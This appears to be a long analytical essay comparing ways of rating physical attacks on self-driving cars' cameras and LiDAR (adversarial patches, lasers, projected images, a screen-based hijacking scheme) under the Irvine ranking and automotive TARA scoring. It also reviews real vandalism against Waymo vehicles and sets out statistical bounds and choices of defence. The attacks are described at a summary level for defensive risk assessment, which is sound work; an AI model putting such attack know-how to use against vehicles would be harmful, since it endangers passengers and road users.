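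If several paths lead to the same damage, the analyst uses the easiest one. Under a rule from EVITA, an earlier automotive security project, a path that needs every step is only as feasible as its hardest step. For the patterned stop sign, the hardest step is probably computing a pattern that works. Chakraborty and Chen gave patches High deployability because sticking one on is easy, so the two methods base their ratings on different steps of the same attack.

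### Points for effort

The standard allows three ways to rate feasibility. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack. Abouelnaga and Jakobs list the points that EVITA uses:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 10, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
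| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, up to a day of access 1, up to a month 4, longer 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, specially made 7, several specially made items 9 |

The standard's own points for elapsed time may differ slightly from these. A total of 0 to 13 means High feasibility, 14 to 19 Medium, 20 to 24 Low, and 25 or more Very Low.

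None of the five factors covers the price of the equipment or the chance that a passer-by will notice the attacker. The equipment factor measures how hard something is to get, so a $10,000 instrument that anyone can order may add only four points to the attack's score. An analyst could account for the risk of being noticed by shortening the window of opportunity, but the table doesn't require this.

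A second method rates feasibility by how far the attacker can be from the target, with remote attacks rated as the most feasible. The third uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a scoring method for software flaws. It calculates

*E = 8.22 × C × V × P × U*

where *C* stands for the complexity of the attack, *V* for how the attacker reaches the target, *P* for the privileges needed and *U* for whether a user has to do something. Neither method has a separate factor for what the attacker knows about the target. That factor carries more points than any other except elapsed time, so two companies can both follow the standard and still get different ratings for the same sticker.

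*PSP Framework* (2023) criticises the points model because analysts can't adjust its weights to suit vehicles, which can produce misleading results. Abouelnaga and Jakobs make almost the opposite complaint, that the standard specifies what analysts should do but not how to assign the values. In practice analysts seem to have plenty of freedom, since the main study of camera attacks dropped one factor and redefined another.

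### How Kühr and colleagues rated camera attacks

That study is *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Kühr, Hamad and colleagues. They reviewed 42 security papers on the chain of hardware and software that turns light into a description of the road, and rated the 38 that contain an attack.

They made four changes or additions to the method:

- Knowledge became 0 points for black-box attacks, 5 for grey-box and 11 for white-box.
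- The window of opportunity became the distance at which the original researchers had tested the attack. Up to 100 metres costs no points, up to 10 metres costs 1, up to 1 metre costs 4, and anything closer than 10 centimetres costs 10.
- They left out elapsed time, because most of the attacks exploit properties of the hardware and they thought the factor would be misleading.
- For impact, they used only safety and operation, and added a category of their own, which rates an attack higher if the attacker can control the resulting error.

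Leaving out elapsed time while keeping the same thresholds makes attacks look easier. An attack with 10 points for the other factors is rated High feasibility, but if it took four months to develop, counting that time would raise the total to 20 and lower the rating to Low.

To get the risk level *R*, Kühr and colleagues number the impact levels *I* and the feasibility levels *F* from 1 to 4 and multiply them. Their equation, as printed, rounds *I × F / 16* to a whole number before multiplying by 5. This must be a slip, because it allows only two results, 1 and 5. Rounding at the end instead,

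*R = 5 × I × F / 16, rounded, with a minimum of 1*

reproduces every value in their published table:

| Impact | Very Low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Like the Irvine formula, this one has the weakness of treating the levels as evenly spaced numbers. An attack with severe impact and Low feasibility scores exactly 2.5, so it falls in the middle category only because halves are rounded up.

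Sorting some of their results into the Irvine classes gives this comparison:

| Irvine class | Irvine score | Risk levels from Kühr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2D printed images | 1 | No ordinary pictures rated |
| 2D patches | 0.67 | 2, 2, 3 and 3 |
| 3D objects | 0.33 | 1 and 2 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 0.07 | 3 |
| Light projection | 0.04 | 5 and 5 for images projected onto objects, 3 for lens flare |
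| Laser and infrared light | 0.04 | 4, 4, 5 and 5 for four attacks relevant to driving |
| Sound | 0.04 | 1 and 1 |

The order clearly reverses for patches, projectors and lasers, but sound comes last in both rankings. In the study by Kühr and colleagues, sound ranks last largely because the sound attacks had a range of less than 10 centimetres.

Kühr and colleagues did not rate the class that Chakraborty and Chen put first, an ordinary photograph of a car or a pedestrian. All the stickers, prints and solid objects they rated have computed patterns or shapes. An ordinary photograph would score only 1 point, for a working distance of up to 10 metres, because it needs no knowledge of the model, no expertise and no unusual equipment. That total gives it High feasibility. Its risk level would be 3, 4 or 5, depending on whether the analyst considers a sudden stop moderate, major or severe. The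 two methods therefore agree fairly well about printed photographs, and their main disagreement starts with patches.

### One sticker and one laser

The attacks that Kühr and colleagues rated include the stop sign with black and white stickers from Eykholt and colleagues. They also include a 2024 attack in which Bhupathiraju and colleagues shone a laser at a traffic light to make the software misread it. Qi Alfred Chen co-wrote the laser paper, and that attack has the highest risk level under the standard but the lowest score in his own ranking.

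The laser shines at a traffic light instead of a sensor, so it could belong to the Irvine class for lasers or the one for light projection. Both classes have the same ratings.

| | Stickers on a stop sign | Laser on a traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | White-box: 11 | Black-box: 0 |
| Expertise | Several experts: 8 | Less than expert: 0 or 3 |
| Working distance | Up to 10 metres: 1 | Up to 100 metres: 0 |
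| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total points | 20 | 4 or 7 |
| Feasibility | Low | High |
| Impact | Major | Severe |
| Risk level under the standard | 2 | 5 |
| Irvine value for deployability | 1 | 1/3 |
| Irvine value for stealthiness | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Irvine value for cost | 1 | 1/3 |
| Irvine score | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The knowledge score makes the most difference. If the sticker attack were black-box, its total would fall to 9, its feasibility would be High and its risk level would be 4. The laser attack would still be one level higher, at 5, because its impact is rated higher.

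Working distance also matters, but only because the stickers' 20 points are the lowest total that counts as Low feasibility. If Eykholt and colleagues had tested them from more than 10 metres away, the total would have been 19 and the risk level 3. For the laser, working distance is how far away the operator can stand, whereas for the stickers it is how close the car has to be to the sign, and the attacker may have left by the time a car gets there.

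The difference in impact is hard to justify. A car may drive into crossing traffic if it mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign or a red light for a green one. If both attacks were rated as having severe impact, the stickers would have a risk level of 3.

In the Irvine ranking, the laser does worse on visibility, price and the skill needed to aim it. The standard has no separate factor for visibility or price, and it adds only 4 points for specialised equipment. A laser attack with a total of 7 points could gain another 6 and still be rated High feasibility.

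### What the attacker has to know

White-box attacks are the norm in research. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviews publications from 2017 to January 2024 on attacks that made a whole vehicle fail, for example by crashing or leaving its lane. Of almost 10,000 papers found, 21 qualified, 18 on cars and three on drones. Most assumed white-box knowledge of the model under attack, and only four treated it as a black box. Nearly all 21 treated the rest of the vehicle as a black box, so the attacker needed to know very little beyond the model itself.

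Three of the four black-box attacks changed the surroundings by quite simple means. One used white dots painted on the road, another painted lines, and the third used projected pictures of people and signs. The fourth injected errors directly into the driving software, which nobody could do from the street. The attack with projected pictures is one of the projector attacks that Kühr and colleagues rated at risk level 5.

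These labels are less certain than a difference of 11 points suggests. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues had at least two people classify each paper, and attacker's knowledge was among the categories they disagreed on most at first, partly because papers don't always state it. They eventually classified the painted lines, a 2020 attack by Boloor and colleagues, as black-box. Kühr and colleagues classified the same attack as grey-box, which adds 5 points. They gave it a risk level of 4, which might have been 5 without those points.

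Treating white-box knowledge as worth 11 points is also questionable. Points in the EVITA table depend on how closely the owner guards the information, with 11 for information that only a few people have, whereas "white-box" describes how much the attacker needs to know. If a manufacturer keeps its model within the company, 7 points might be more accurate. The sticker attack would then total 16 points, with Medium feasibility and a risk level of 3. Anyone can download the models in an open-source system such as OpenPilot, so white-box knowledge of them should add 0 points, and a sticker attack on such a system could have a risk level of 4.

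An attacker can also try to do without knowledge of the target model. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider white-box attacks unrealistic on the road unless the model leaks or the attacker has a close substitute. Transfer attacks use such a substitute. Public detectors are free, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the target and the 11 points no longer apply.

However, feasibility under the standard means the effort needed for an attack that succeeds. Transferred patterns failed every time on three of the four commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested, so the black-box rating would be wrong for those cars. The points for white-box knowledge are a reasonable penalty there, since an attacker would need to learn something about the model to do better.

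The penalty is far too high for the one vulnerable car. Someone proficient with public detectors could print the six stop-sign patterns, borrow such a car and find out within hours which ones work. The attack would score 3 points for expertise, 1 for distance, and 0 for knowledge, equipment and a day's work. Feasibility would be High, and with major impact the risk level would be 4.

Transfer therefore makes the white-box assumption less limiting for some cars but has hardly any effect for others. A single rating for "stickers on a stop sign" doesn't reflect that difference, and neither does the single Irvine score for patches. A manufacturer can find out whether attacks transfer to its own cars by testing them with patterns computed on public models. If any pattern works, the manufacturer should rate the attack as black-box.

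### Two more ratings of similar attacks

The low rating for stickers doesn't follow from the standard itself, because another TARA reached a different conclusion. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) combined a TARA with HARA (hazard analysis and risk assessment), the procedure for malfunctions in the safety standard ISO 26262, and applied both to camera perception in Level 3 and 4 cars. HARA rates how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and whether the driver could still prevent it.

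One of their threats is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the software see an empty road. They rated its impact High because it could cause a crash and its feasibility Medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, which gave a combined risk of High. To treat the risk, they suggested training the model on adversarial examples and making it more robust to physical changes.

Two teams applied the same standard to similar attacks and disagreed about both the result and the reason for it. Kühr and colleagues considered stickers difficult because of the knowledge they require, and barely lowered the feasibility rating for the need to be nearby. Pavlitska and colleagues gave the need to be nearby as their only reason for not rating the feasibility High, and didn't mention knowledge of the model.

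Stealth does affect one of the feasibility ratings by Pavlitska and colleagues. They rated an attack with a physically implausible object Low because the car's own monitor, rather than a passer-by, could detect it if it checked for such objects. They also rated poisoning training data with manipulated images as easier than putting a sticker on a car, which is surprising if the attacker is an outsider without access to a manufacturer's data. They describe all their ratings as subjective, based on their own judgement rather than on incidents or a panel of experts.

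Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology*, used DREAD instead of the automotive standard. The name stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. They scored 42 threats to self-driving cars on each of the five, using values from 1 to 4, and took the average:

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
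|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial visual input | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| LiDAR blinding | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Tampering with the environment, including printed images | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Destroying the sensors | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |

Adversarial visual input shares the highest average in the table with five other threats, including false GPS signals and a breach of cloud data. As in the Irvine ranking, patches come ahead of lasers. But printed images, which come first in the Irvine ranking, are near the bottom here, with the lowest possible exploitability value. It is unclear why a printed picture would be so much harder to use than an adversarial pattern, since both have to be printed.

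The entries also overlap. A patch on a stop sign is both an adversarial input and a change to the environment, so an analyst could score it 3.8 or 2.8, depending on which row they used. Some of the table's averages are also wrong. The values for one attack on the car's modem average 3.2, but its listed score is 2.6. The table is therefore weak evidence for any particular order.

### The case for each method

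Wong Paz and colleagues unintentionally give a good argument for the Irvine approach. They give smashing a car's sensors the same score as printed images, but add that they expect it to happen rarely because such attacks are "loud and obvious". They had to correct the score in a comment because DREAD doesn't account for the attacker's fear of being noticed. The points in the automotive standard don't account for it either. An estimate of what people are likely to try next year needs to include visibility and price, and of these four teams, only Chakraborty and Chen rate both directly.

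One argument for the standard is that it accounts for harm, which the Irvine scores leave out. A manufacturer can't decide on likelihood alone whether to prevent a wrong speed limit on the display or a collision. The standard also applies to the whole vehicle, so a company can compare a sticker attack with a stolen software key on one scale.

The effort an attack takes may also be a safer basis for design than whether attackers would choose it, because a car stays on the road for many years and people's motives can change faster than its cameras. EVITA's list of possible attackers includes insurance fraudsters, hackers who want a reputation, and terrorist organisations. A cost of $10,000 would not deter a well-funded group, and some attackers may want to be noticed. For them, the Irvine values for cost and stealth are too low, and the standard's focus on what is possible makes more sense.

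The points are also easier to check. The sticker attack totals 20 points, but a reader who doubts that it needs several experts can recalculate with one, which gives a total of 18 and a risk level of 3. The Irvine levels have no such breakdown, so a reader who doubts a Low rating can't check it this way.

Adding the missing factors to each method would bring the two rankings closer together but would not make them agree. If the standard had a visibility factor worth up to 10 points and the laser on the traffic light received all 10, its total would rise from 7 to 17 and its risk level would fall to 4. Raising its equipment score from 4 to 9 to reflect the price would bring the total to 22 and the risk level to 3, which is still above the stickers' 2, even if the stickers received no points for visibility. Under the Irvine method, patches would stay well above lasers even if the need for white-box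 knowledge cut the patches' score to a third.

The order changes more easily if the analyst assumes the attacker needs less knowledge. If a published pattern works on the target car, a layman can copy it without knowing anything about the model, and the stickers' total falls from 20 points to 1. Their risk level would then be 4, above the 3 for a laser penalised for visibility and price, so the standard would order the two attacks as the Irvine ranking does.

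## What people have actually done to self-driving cars

The Irvine ranking and the ratings made under the automotive standard are both based on researchers' judgement. One way to test them is to compare them with what people have done to self-driving cars on public roads. So far, people have mostly used rocks, knives, eggs, traffic cones and fire.

### Cones, eggs and fire

| Date | Place | What happened | Count |
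|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Phoenix area | People threw rocks at Waymo vans, slashed tyres and tried to run vans off the road | At least 21 attacks |
| July 2023 | San Francisco | Protesters put traffic cones on robotaxis | Unknown |
| 10 February 2024 | San Francisco | A crowd burned a Waymo | 1 car |
| June 2024 | San Francisco | One person allegedly slashed Waymo tyres | 17 incidents in three days |
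| June 2025 | Los Angeles | People smashed or burned Waymos during protests | At least 6 cars |
| July 2025 | San Francisco | Pranksters all ordered Waymos to one dead-end street | 50 cars |
| July 2026 | Los Angeles | A man pulled pieces off a Waymo's LiDAR | 1 car |
| September to November 2026 | Denver | One man blocked Waymos and threw eggs at them | About 30 incidents |

The 2018 count comes from police reports covered by the New York Times, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018*. Some attackers had a grievance. One couple, who said a van had nearly hit their ten-year-old son, admitted to braking hard in front of the vans or forcing them to pull over.

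The cone protest was more organised. Fortune (2023) describes a video in which a group called Safe Street Rebel told viewers to place a cone gently on the bonnet of an empty robotaxi. *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024) explains that this makes the car stop. The campaign, called the "Week of Cone", came just before a hearing on whether Waymo and its rival Cruise could operate in San Francisco around the clock. The group complained that robotaxis block buses and emergency vehicles, add to traffic and spy on people.

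The motives for the fires are less clear. The 2024 crowd was celebrating Lunar New Year in Chinatown when about ten people broke the car's windows and set off fireworks inside it. Mollman could not tell whether they disliked robotaxis or the party had got out of hand. In Los Angeles, people were protesting against immigration raids. Mathews (2025) says in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* that the cars may simply have been in the wrong place. Waymo said the passengers had got out first.

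Other attackers have struck with passengers on board, including in some of the 2024 tyre slashings, according to Futurism's *Woman Arrested for Vandalizing More than a Dozen Self-Driving Waymo Vehicles*. In Denver, the man would stop his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, surround the Waymo with cones so it could not move, and throw eggs at it. One passenger filmed an attack from inside and thought the man had not noticed him, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*.

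The prank with 50 cars took place in July, according to Bedigan (2025) and SFist (2025), but became public only on 12 October 2025, when its organiser, the software engineer Riley Walz, posted about it. Nobody got into the cars, and each person paid a $5 no-show fee, for a group total of about $250. Walz says Waymo stopped all rides within two blocks until morning. *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) presents this as a cybersecurity problem, although the group only used the app as any customer could.

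Only one attack in the table targeted a perception sensor. The Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026) describes a man standing on the roof of a Waymo and tearing at its LiDAR with his hands. Sato and colleagues spent about $13,700 on equipment to attack the same kind of sensor with lasers.

### Scoring a traffic cone

None of these attacks fits the eight Irvine classes, because none deceives the perception software. The cone on the bonnet is real, and stopping is a sensible response. The three Irvine metrics should still apply, and a cone has Low cost, High deployability and Low stealthiness, so it scores 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 0.33. This is half the score of a patch, yet protesters have used cones in public and nobody is known to have used a patch against a robotaxi.

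The record therefore supports the idea that people choose cheap, easy attacks, but gives little support to the idea that they avoid conspicuous ones. The second conclusion is weaker because conspicuous attacks are the ones that witnesses film and newspapers report, while someone who quietly put a poster by the road would not appear in the table.

The record also doesn't show which of the two rankings is right, because they differ on patches and lasers, and the table contains neither. A cone would get High feasibility under the automotive standard too, since it takes no expertise, special equipment or secret knowledge.

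### A Toyota wrapped against surveillance cameras

In August 2026, the security specialist Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computed pattern. By the Irvine definitions this is a coated camouflage sticker, but its target was a Flock camera, not a self-driving car. Flock's roadside cameras photograph passing cars and read their number plates. TechSpot reports that his project, noRecognition, first tested the pattern in public at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, with the video producer Donut Media. Swearingen wants to stop surveillance software from recognising people and vehicles, and in Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) he calls privacy a fundamental right.

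Swearingen said the test had proved the pattern effective. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* pointed out that the public evidence at that point was one test on one camera, with no independent audit or raw data. The project had also tried its patterns on 11 commercial vision models and had not found a pattern that reliably fooled them all.

Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes a later video by Donut Media that showed a more modest result. Without the wrap, the camera's software detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. According to Swearingen, the camera saves a picture only if confidence is at least 75%. It still detected the car when the bodywork was covered, and at times the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.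 The wrap can work under some conditions, but the only evidence comes from its maker and his partner.

Carscoops also calls wrapping a car costly and time-consuming, so the Irvine rating of Low cost for this class looks doubtful. Chakraborty and Chen could defend the rating by comparing the wrap with a laser.

The test is weak evidence about self-driving cars, which use different software and often have LiDAR. But it suggests that adversarial patterns could become common on streets without anyone intending to attack a car. noRecognition also sells clothing, and its Kickstarter campaign raised more than $40,000 against a target of $5,000, according to Centrum.cz. People who wear its patterns to avoid surveillance could put themselves in danger if the patterns also hid them from a car that relies on cameras, as the patterned T-shirt did in the simulation by Wang, Luo and colleagues.

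### What a record of zero can show

Three searches on 4 December 2026, one each of the web, the news and research papers, found no confirmed case of anyone using a computed pattern, a laser or a false signal to harm a self-driving car on a public road. The news search covered only lasers, and none of the three looked specifically for false GPS signals or fake road signs, so the searches may have missed a case.

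Even a true zero would not mean that the risk is zero. Suppose each of *N* trips has the same chance *q* of a harmful attack, independently of the others. The chance of no attacks at all is *(1 − q)ᴺ*. The highest *q* that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − q)ᴺ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3 / N*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Waymo reported about 15 million trips in 2025. If none of them involved a harmful attack of this kind, the upper bound is 3 / 15,000,000, or one attack per 5 million trips. Distance gives a similar bound. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, so zero attacks over that distance would put the bound at one per 90 million miles.

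A bound of one harmful attack in 5 million trips still allows three a year over 15 million trips, or 30 a year if there were ten times as many trips at the same rate. The bound applies only to Waymo, whose cars have several kinds of sensor, and may be too low for cars that rely on cameras.

The bound also applies only to attacks that do harm, whereas the Irvine ranking is about attempts. People could have put patterns on hundreds of signs without affecting a single Waymo, and the bound would be the same. Attacks also aren't spread evenly over trips, since one person can carry out dozens in a few weeks.

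### Attacks that nobody notices

The calculation assumes that someone notices and reports every harmful attack. If only a fraction *d* of them enter the record, the bound becomes

*q ≈ 3 / (d × N)*

| Share of harmful attacks recorded (*d*) | Harmful attacks that zero records would allow in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 23% | 13 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |

The 23% comes from Denver, where Waymo told police that it had about 30 recorded incidents involving the same man and pursued charges in seven, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. A database of criminal complaints might therefore include only seven of the 30. A database of prosecutions might include none, because the eggs had caused no damage and so prosecutors initially saw no crime. In Arizona in 2018, Waymo sometimes refused to give police its video, and drivers often asked police not to prosecute.

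Those attacks were easy to recognise, but an attack on perception could look like an ordinary fault. Ahwatukee Foothills News' *Waymo endures accidents and harassment in Chandler* describes a van that stopped without warning in the middle of a road in October 2020, displaying a message to the effect of "stop recommended", and was then hit by another vehicle. A creation attack could result in the same police report, though nothing suggests that anyone caused this stop deliberately.

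The stealthiest attacks probably have the lowest *d*, so the record is weakest as evidence against the use of printed images, the class that Chakraborty and Chen put first. Someone is more likely to notice a laser on a tripod.

The rule of three also gives an upper bound on the share of recorded attacks that use these methods. Leaving out the cone protest and the 50-car prank, the table contains about 75 attacks, and none of the reports describes a computed pattern, a laser or a false signal. The upper bound is therefore 3 / 75, or 4%. But two people account for 47 of the attacks. Counting each person once leaves about 30, which raises the bound to 10%.

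### Why motives change the ranking

The Irvine formula weights its three metrics equally for every attacker, but the incidents suggest that the weights depend on what the attacker wants.

Protesters want an audience, and Safe Street Rebel published a video of its method and invited others to copy it. Being seen helped the group, so stealth had no value to it. For protesters, the analyst could give stealth no weight, or reverse its values as Chakraborty and Chen do for cost, so that Low stealthiness counts as 1 and High as 1/3.

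A prankster may want secrecy at first and attention later. Walz's group had to keep the plan from Waymo beforehand, but he later took credit for it publicly, so he can't have worried much about an investigator identifying him. Cost mattered more, since few people would have joined if the prank had cost them $1,000 each.

A thief has to worry about witnesses during the theft and cameras afterwards. In 2025, a man in Los Angeles allegedly tried to get behind the wheel of a Waymo and drive away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'* (2026). Police took him into custody. None of the incidents in the table is a confirmed robbery of a passenger, but a robber would mainly need the car to stop, and the Denver incidents show that people can stop one without an adversarial pattern.

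Attackers may also hope to profit from a stopped car. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, suggest that a rival company could use such attacks to damage a competitor's reputation, or that someone could want to block traffic for political or financial reasons. They tested three versions of planning software from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and found nine weaknesses that ordinary objects or vehicles could trigger. Seven could make the car stop permanently, for example because of cardboard boxes entirely off the road. Passers-by would probably take such a box for rubbish, so it would score 1 on the Irvine levels. The ranking leaves out this attack because the perception software detects the box correctly and the error is in planning.

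The Denver man's Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers, and Jalopnik suggests that he resented losing income to robotaxis. That motive is a guess, because police have not publicly identified him.

### Hijacking a passenger for profit

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to take a passenger somewhere without anyone noticing. A car with a screen on its back drives in front of the victim's car and displays computed patterns that influence the victim's steering. A camera on the attacker's car records the response, and software changes the pattern if the victim's car does not turn as intended. Both cars obey traffic rules throughout, so neither the passenger nor anyone outside has reason to be suspicious. The researchers say possible targets include a visitor who doesn't know the city, a vehicle carrying cash and a politically important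 passenger.

In simulation, the attack took the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, or 87%. The researchers also tested it on a small-scale car, but not on a full-size vehicle. The attacker must either know the victim's driving model or rely on patterns developed for another model also working on the victim's. Either way, the attacker needs a suitable car and has to stay in front of the victim. A robotaxi that checks its route against a map and reports its position to the operator might reveal the detour quickly, even if the passenger suspected nothing.

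The screen would probably rate High for cost and Low for deployability on the Irvine levels. Its stealthiness could be High because some vehicles already carry advertising screens. The next table compares the screen's score for three kinds of attacker. The stealth values are reversed for the protester. For the well-funded hijacker, cost has no weight and stealth counts twice.

| Attack | Equal weights | Protester | Well-funded hijacker |
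|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Patch | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Traffic cone | 0.33 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Screen on a car in front | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Laser | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The cone moves from third place to first for the protester and to fourth for the hijacker. Printed images still rank first for the hijacker, which is misleading because a picture of a pedestrian can stop a car but can't lead it across a city. An analyst should therefore score only the attacks that could achieve the attacker's aim.

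To produce one ranking for all attackers, an analyst would have to estimate how common each motive is and weight the scores by those estimates. The incidents so far suggest that anger, protest and pranks should get most of the weight. But a successful hijacker would try to leave no record, so hijackers could make up a larger share of attackers than the news suggests.

### How software security checks its predictions

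People who protect ordinary software also know of far more flaws than they can fix quickly, and attackers use only a small share of them. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), published by FIRST, an international association of security teams, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model calculates this from facts such as the flaw's age and whether working attack code is public. Its developers train the model on attempts that monitoring systems have detected on real networks, and compare its predictions with later attempts.

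Coverage and efficiency measure how useful the scores are. Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that had high scores, and efficiency is the share of high-scoring flaws that were attacked. Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws and fixes the 100 with the highest scores. Attackers then try 50 of the 1,000, including 40 that the company has fixed. Coverage is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and efficiency is 40 out of 100, or 40%. Analysts can also check whether the scores are calibrated.

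Like the Irvine scores, EPSS concerns attempts rather than harm, but it covers a fixed period. It draws on data about hundreds of thousands of flaws and a steady supply of recorded attacks. The Irvine ranking has only eight classes and no confirmed attacks, so nobody can calculate its coverage or calibration yet.

To test a vehicle ranking in the same way, researchers would need:

- The number of trips or miles driven in each city, separated by type of sensor.
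- Every suspected attempt, including those that failed or did no harm, sorted into agreed attack classes.
- Sensor recordings of unexplained stops and missed signs, so that someone can look for a pattern or a beam afterwards.
- The number of separate attackers, so that one persistent person doesn't dominate the results.
- The attacker's motive, where police or the company have established it.

Even a few recorded attacks would help rank patches against lasers. If the two were equally likely to be used, the chance that the first five recorded attacks with either would all use patches is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Five patch attacks by five separate attackers, with no laser attacks among them, would therefore be fairly good evidence for the Irvine order, provided that patch attacks were no more likely than laser attacks to be recorded.

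Researchers could also estimate what share of attacks go unnoticed by placing harmless test pictures on a closed road and counting how many the company's reviewers find in the recordings without being told where to look. If the reviewers found 20 out of 100, *d* would be about 20% for that kind of picture, and a record of zero in 2025 would be consistent with up to 15 harmful attacks instead of three.

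## Choosing defences with a ranking

The Irvine scores can help a manufacturer decide whether to spend money on a sign database or a better LiDAR, but only in combination with each attack's chance of success, the harm it does and the price of the defence. Reports of egg-throwing and slashed tyres aren't enough to make that choice. Manufacturers make this decision in the treatment step of a TARA.

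### From likelihood to priority

The formula for expected harm also gives an attack's priority if its relative likelihood of use, *L*, replaces the number of attempts. *H* is still the average harm, and *p* counts only system-level successes:

*priority = L × p × H*

A defence removes a fraction *r* of that priority. If it works against several attacks, its value for money is

*(r₁ × priority₁ + r₂ × priority₂ + …) / cost*

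The Irvine scores are not probabilities, so any example that uses them for *L* is only illustrative. A better word for them is "possibility", which *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* uses for a likelihood divided by the highest likelihood in the set.

| | Patch on a sign | Laser aimed at a LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood | 0.67 | 0.037 |
| Chance of success | 6.67% (commercial cars) | 90% (assumed) |
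| Likelihood × success | 0.044 | 0.033 |

The patch's lead over the laser shrinks from 18 times to about 1.3 times. If a successful laser attack does twice as much harm as a successful patch attack, the laser has the higher priority.

Both success figures could be far off, since nobody has measured either on a car driving itself at normal speed. Patches are also getting better at fooling models they weren't computed on. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch computed on two detectors together and tested on a third. With a plain white patch in the picture, the third detector scored 52.1 out of 100 for accuracy. Two older patches, each computed on one detector, reduced this to 37.5 and 40.1, and the new patch reduced it to 32.1. If such improvements doubled the success rate on commercial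 cars, the patch's lead over the laser would also double. But these are digital results, and the paper gives no success rate for its printed patches.

Success rates also have to measure the same outcome to be comparable. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered a full-size Audi with a computed pattern and photographed it with several cameras. On average, models that the attackers had no access to missed the car in 51% of the cases where they had detected it in normal paint. Multiplying that by the Irvine score of 0.44 gives 0.23, five times the figure for patches. But the 51% measures missed detections, and the 6.67% for patches comes from tests of complete commercial systems. If camouflage changed the autonomous vehicle's driving in only 10% of attempts, it would tie with patches.

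Suppose a map check costs $20 a car and removes 75% of the harm from sign patches, while a more resistant LiDAR costs an extra $100 and removes 90% of the harm from lasers. If both attacks are equally harmful, the two defences remove almost the same amount of harm, 0.033 and 0.030, but the map check removes more than five times as much per dollar. In this example, the price of the defences matters more than the ranking of the attacks.

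Relative scores can show which defence to buy first, but not whether any is worth buying, because they don't show how many attacks to expect. Fitting the map check to 10,000 cars would cost $200,000. If a successful attack costs $500,000 on average, the check pays for itself after about eight attempts to use sign patches on those cars (8 × 6.67% × 75% × $500,000 = $200,000).

### Measuring depth with LiDAR

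LiDAR points from a poster of a pedestrian all lie on one flat surface instead of following the shape of a body. Software that compares camera detections with the point cloud can therefore reject the detection. This helps most with a poster beside the road, because a board standing in the lane is a real obstacle that the car should brake for anyway.

A depth check can also find a parked car that a patch or camouflage has hidden from the camera, because a printed pattern doesn't change the car's shape. But it can't read a stop sign, and it can't identify a fake one by its flatness, because real signs are flat too.

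Depth estimated from two cameras is a poor substitute, because a patch can distort it too. The attack in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* caused large errors in every condition tested, including simulated rain and changes in lighting, distance and angle.

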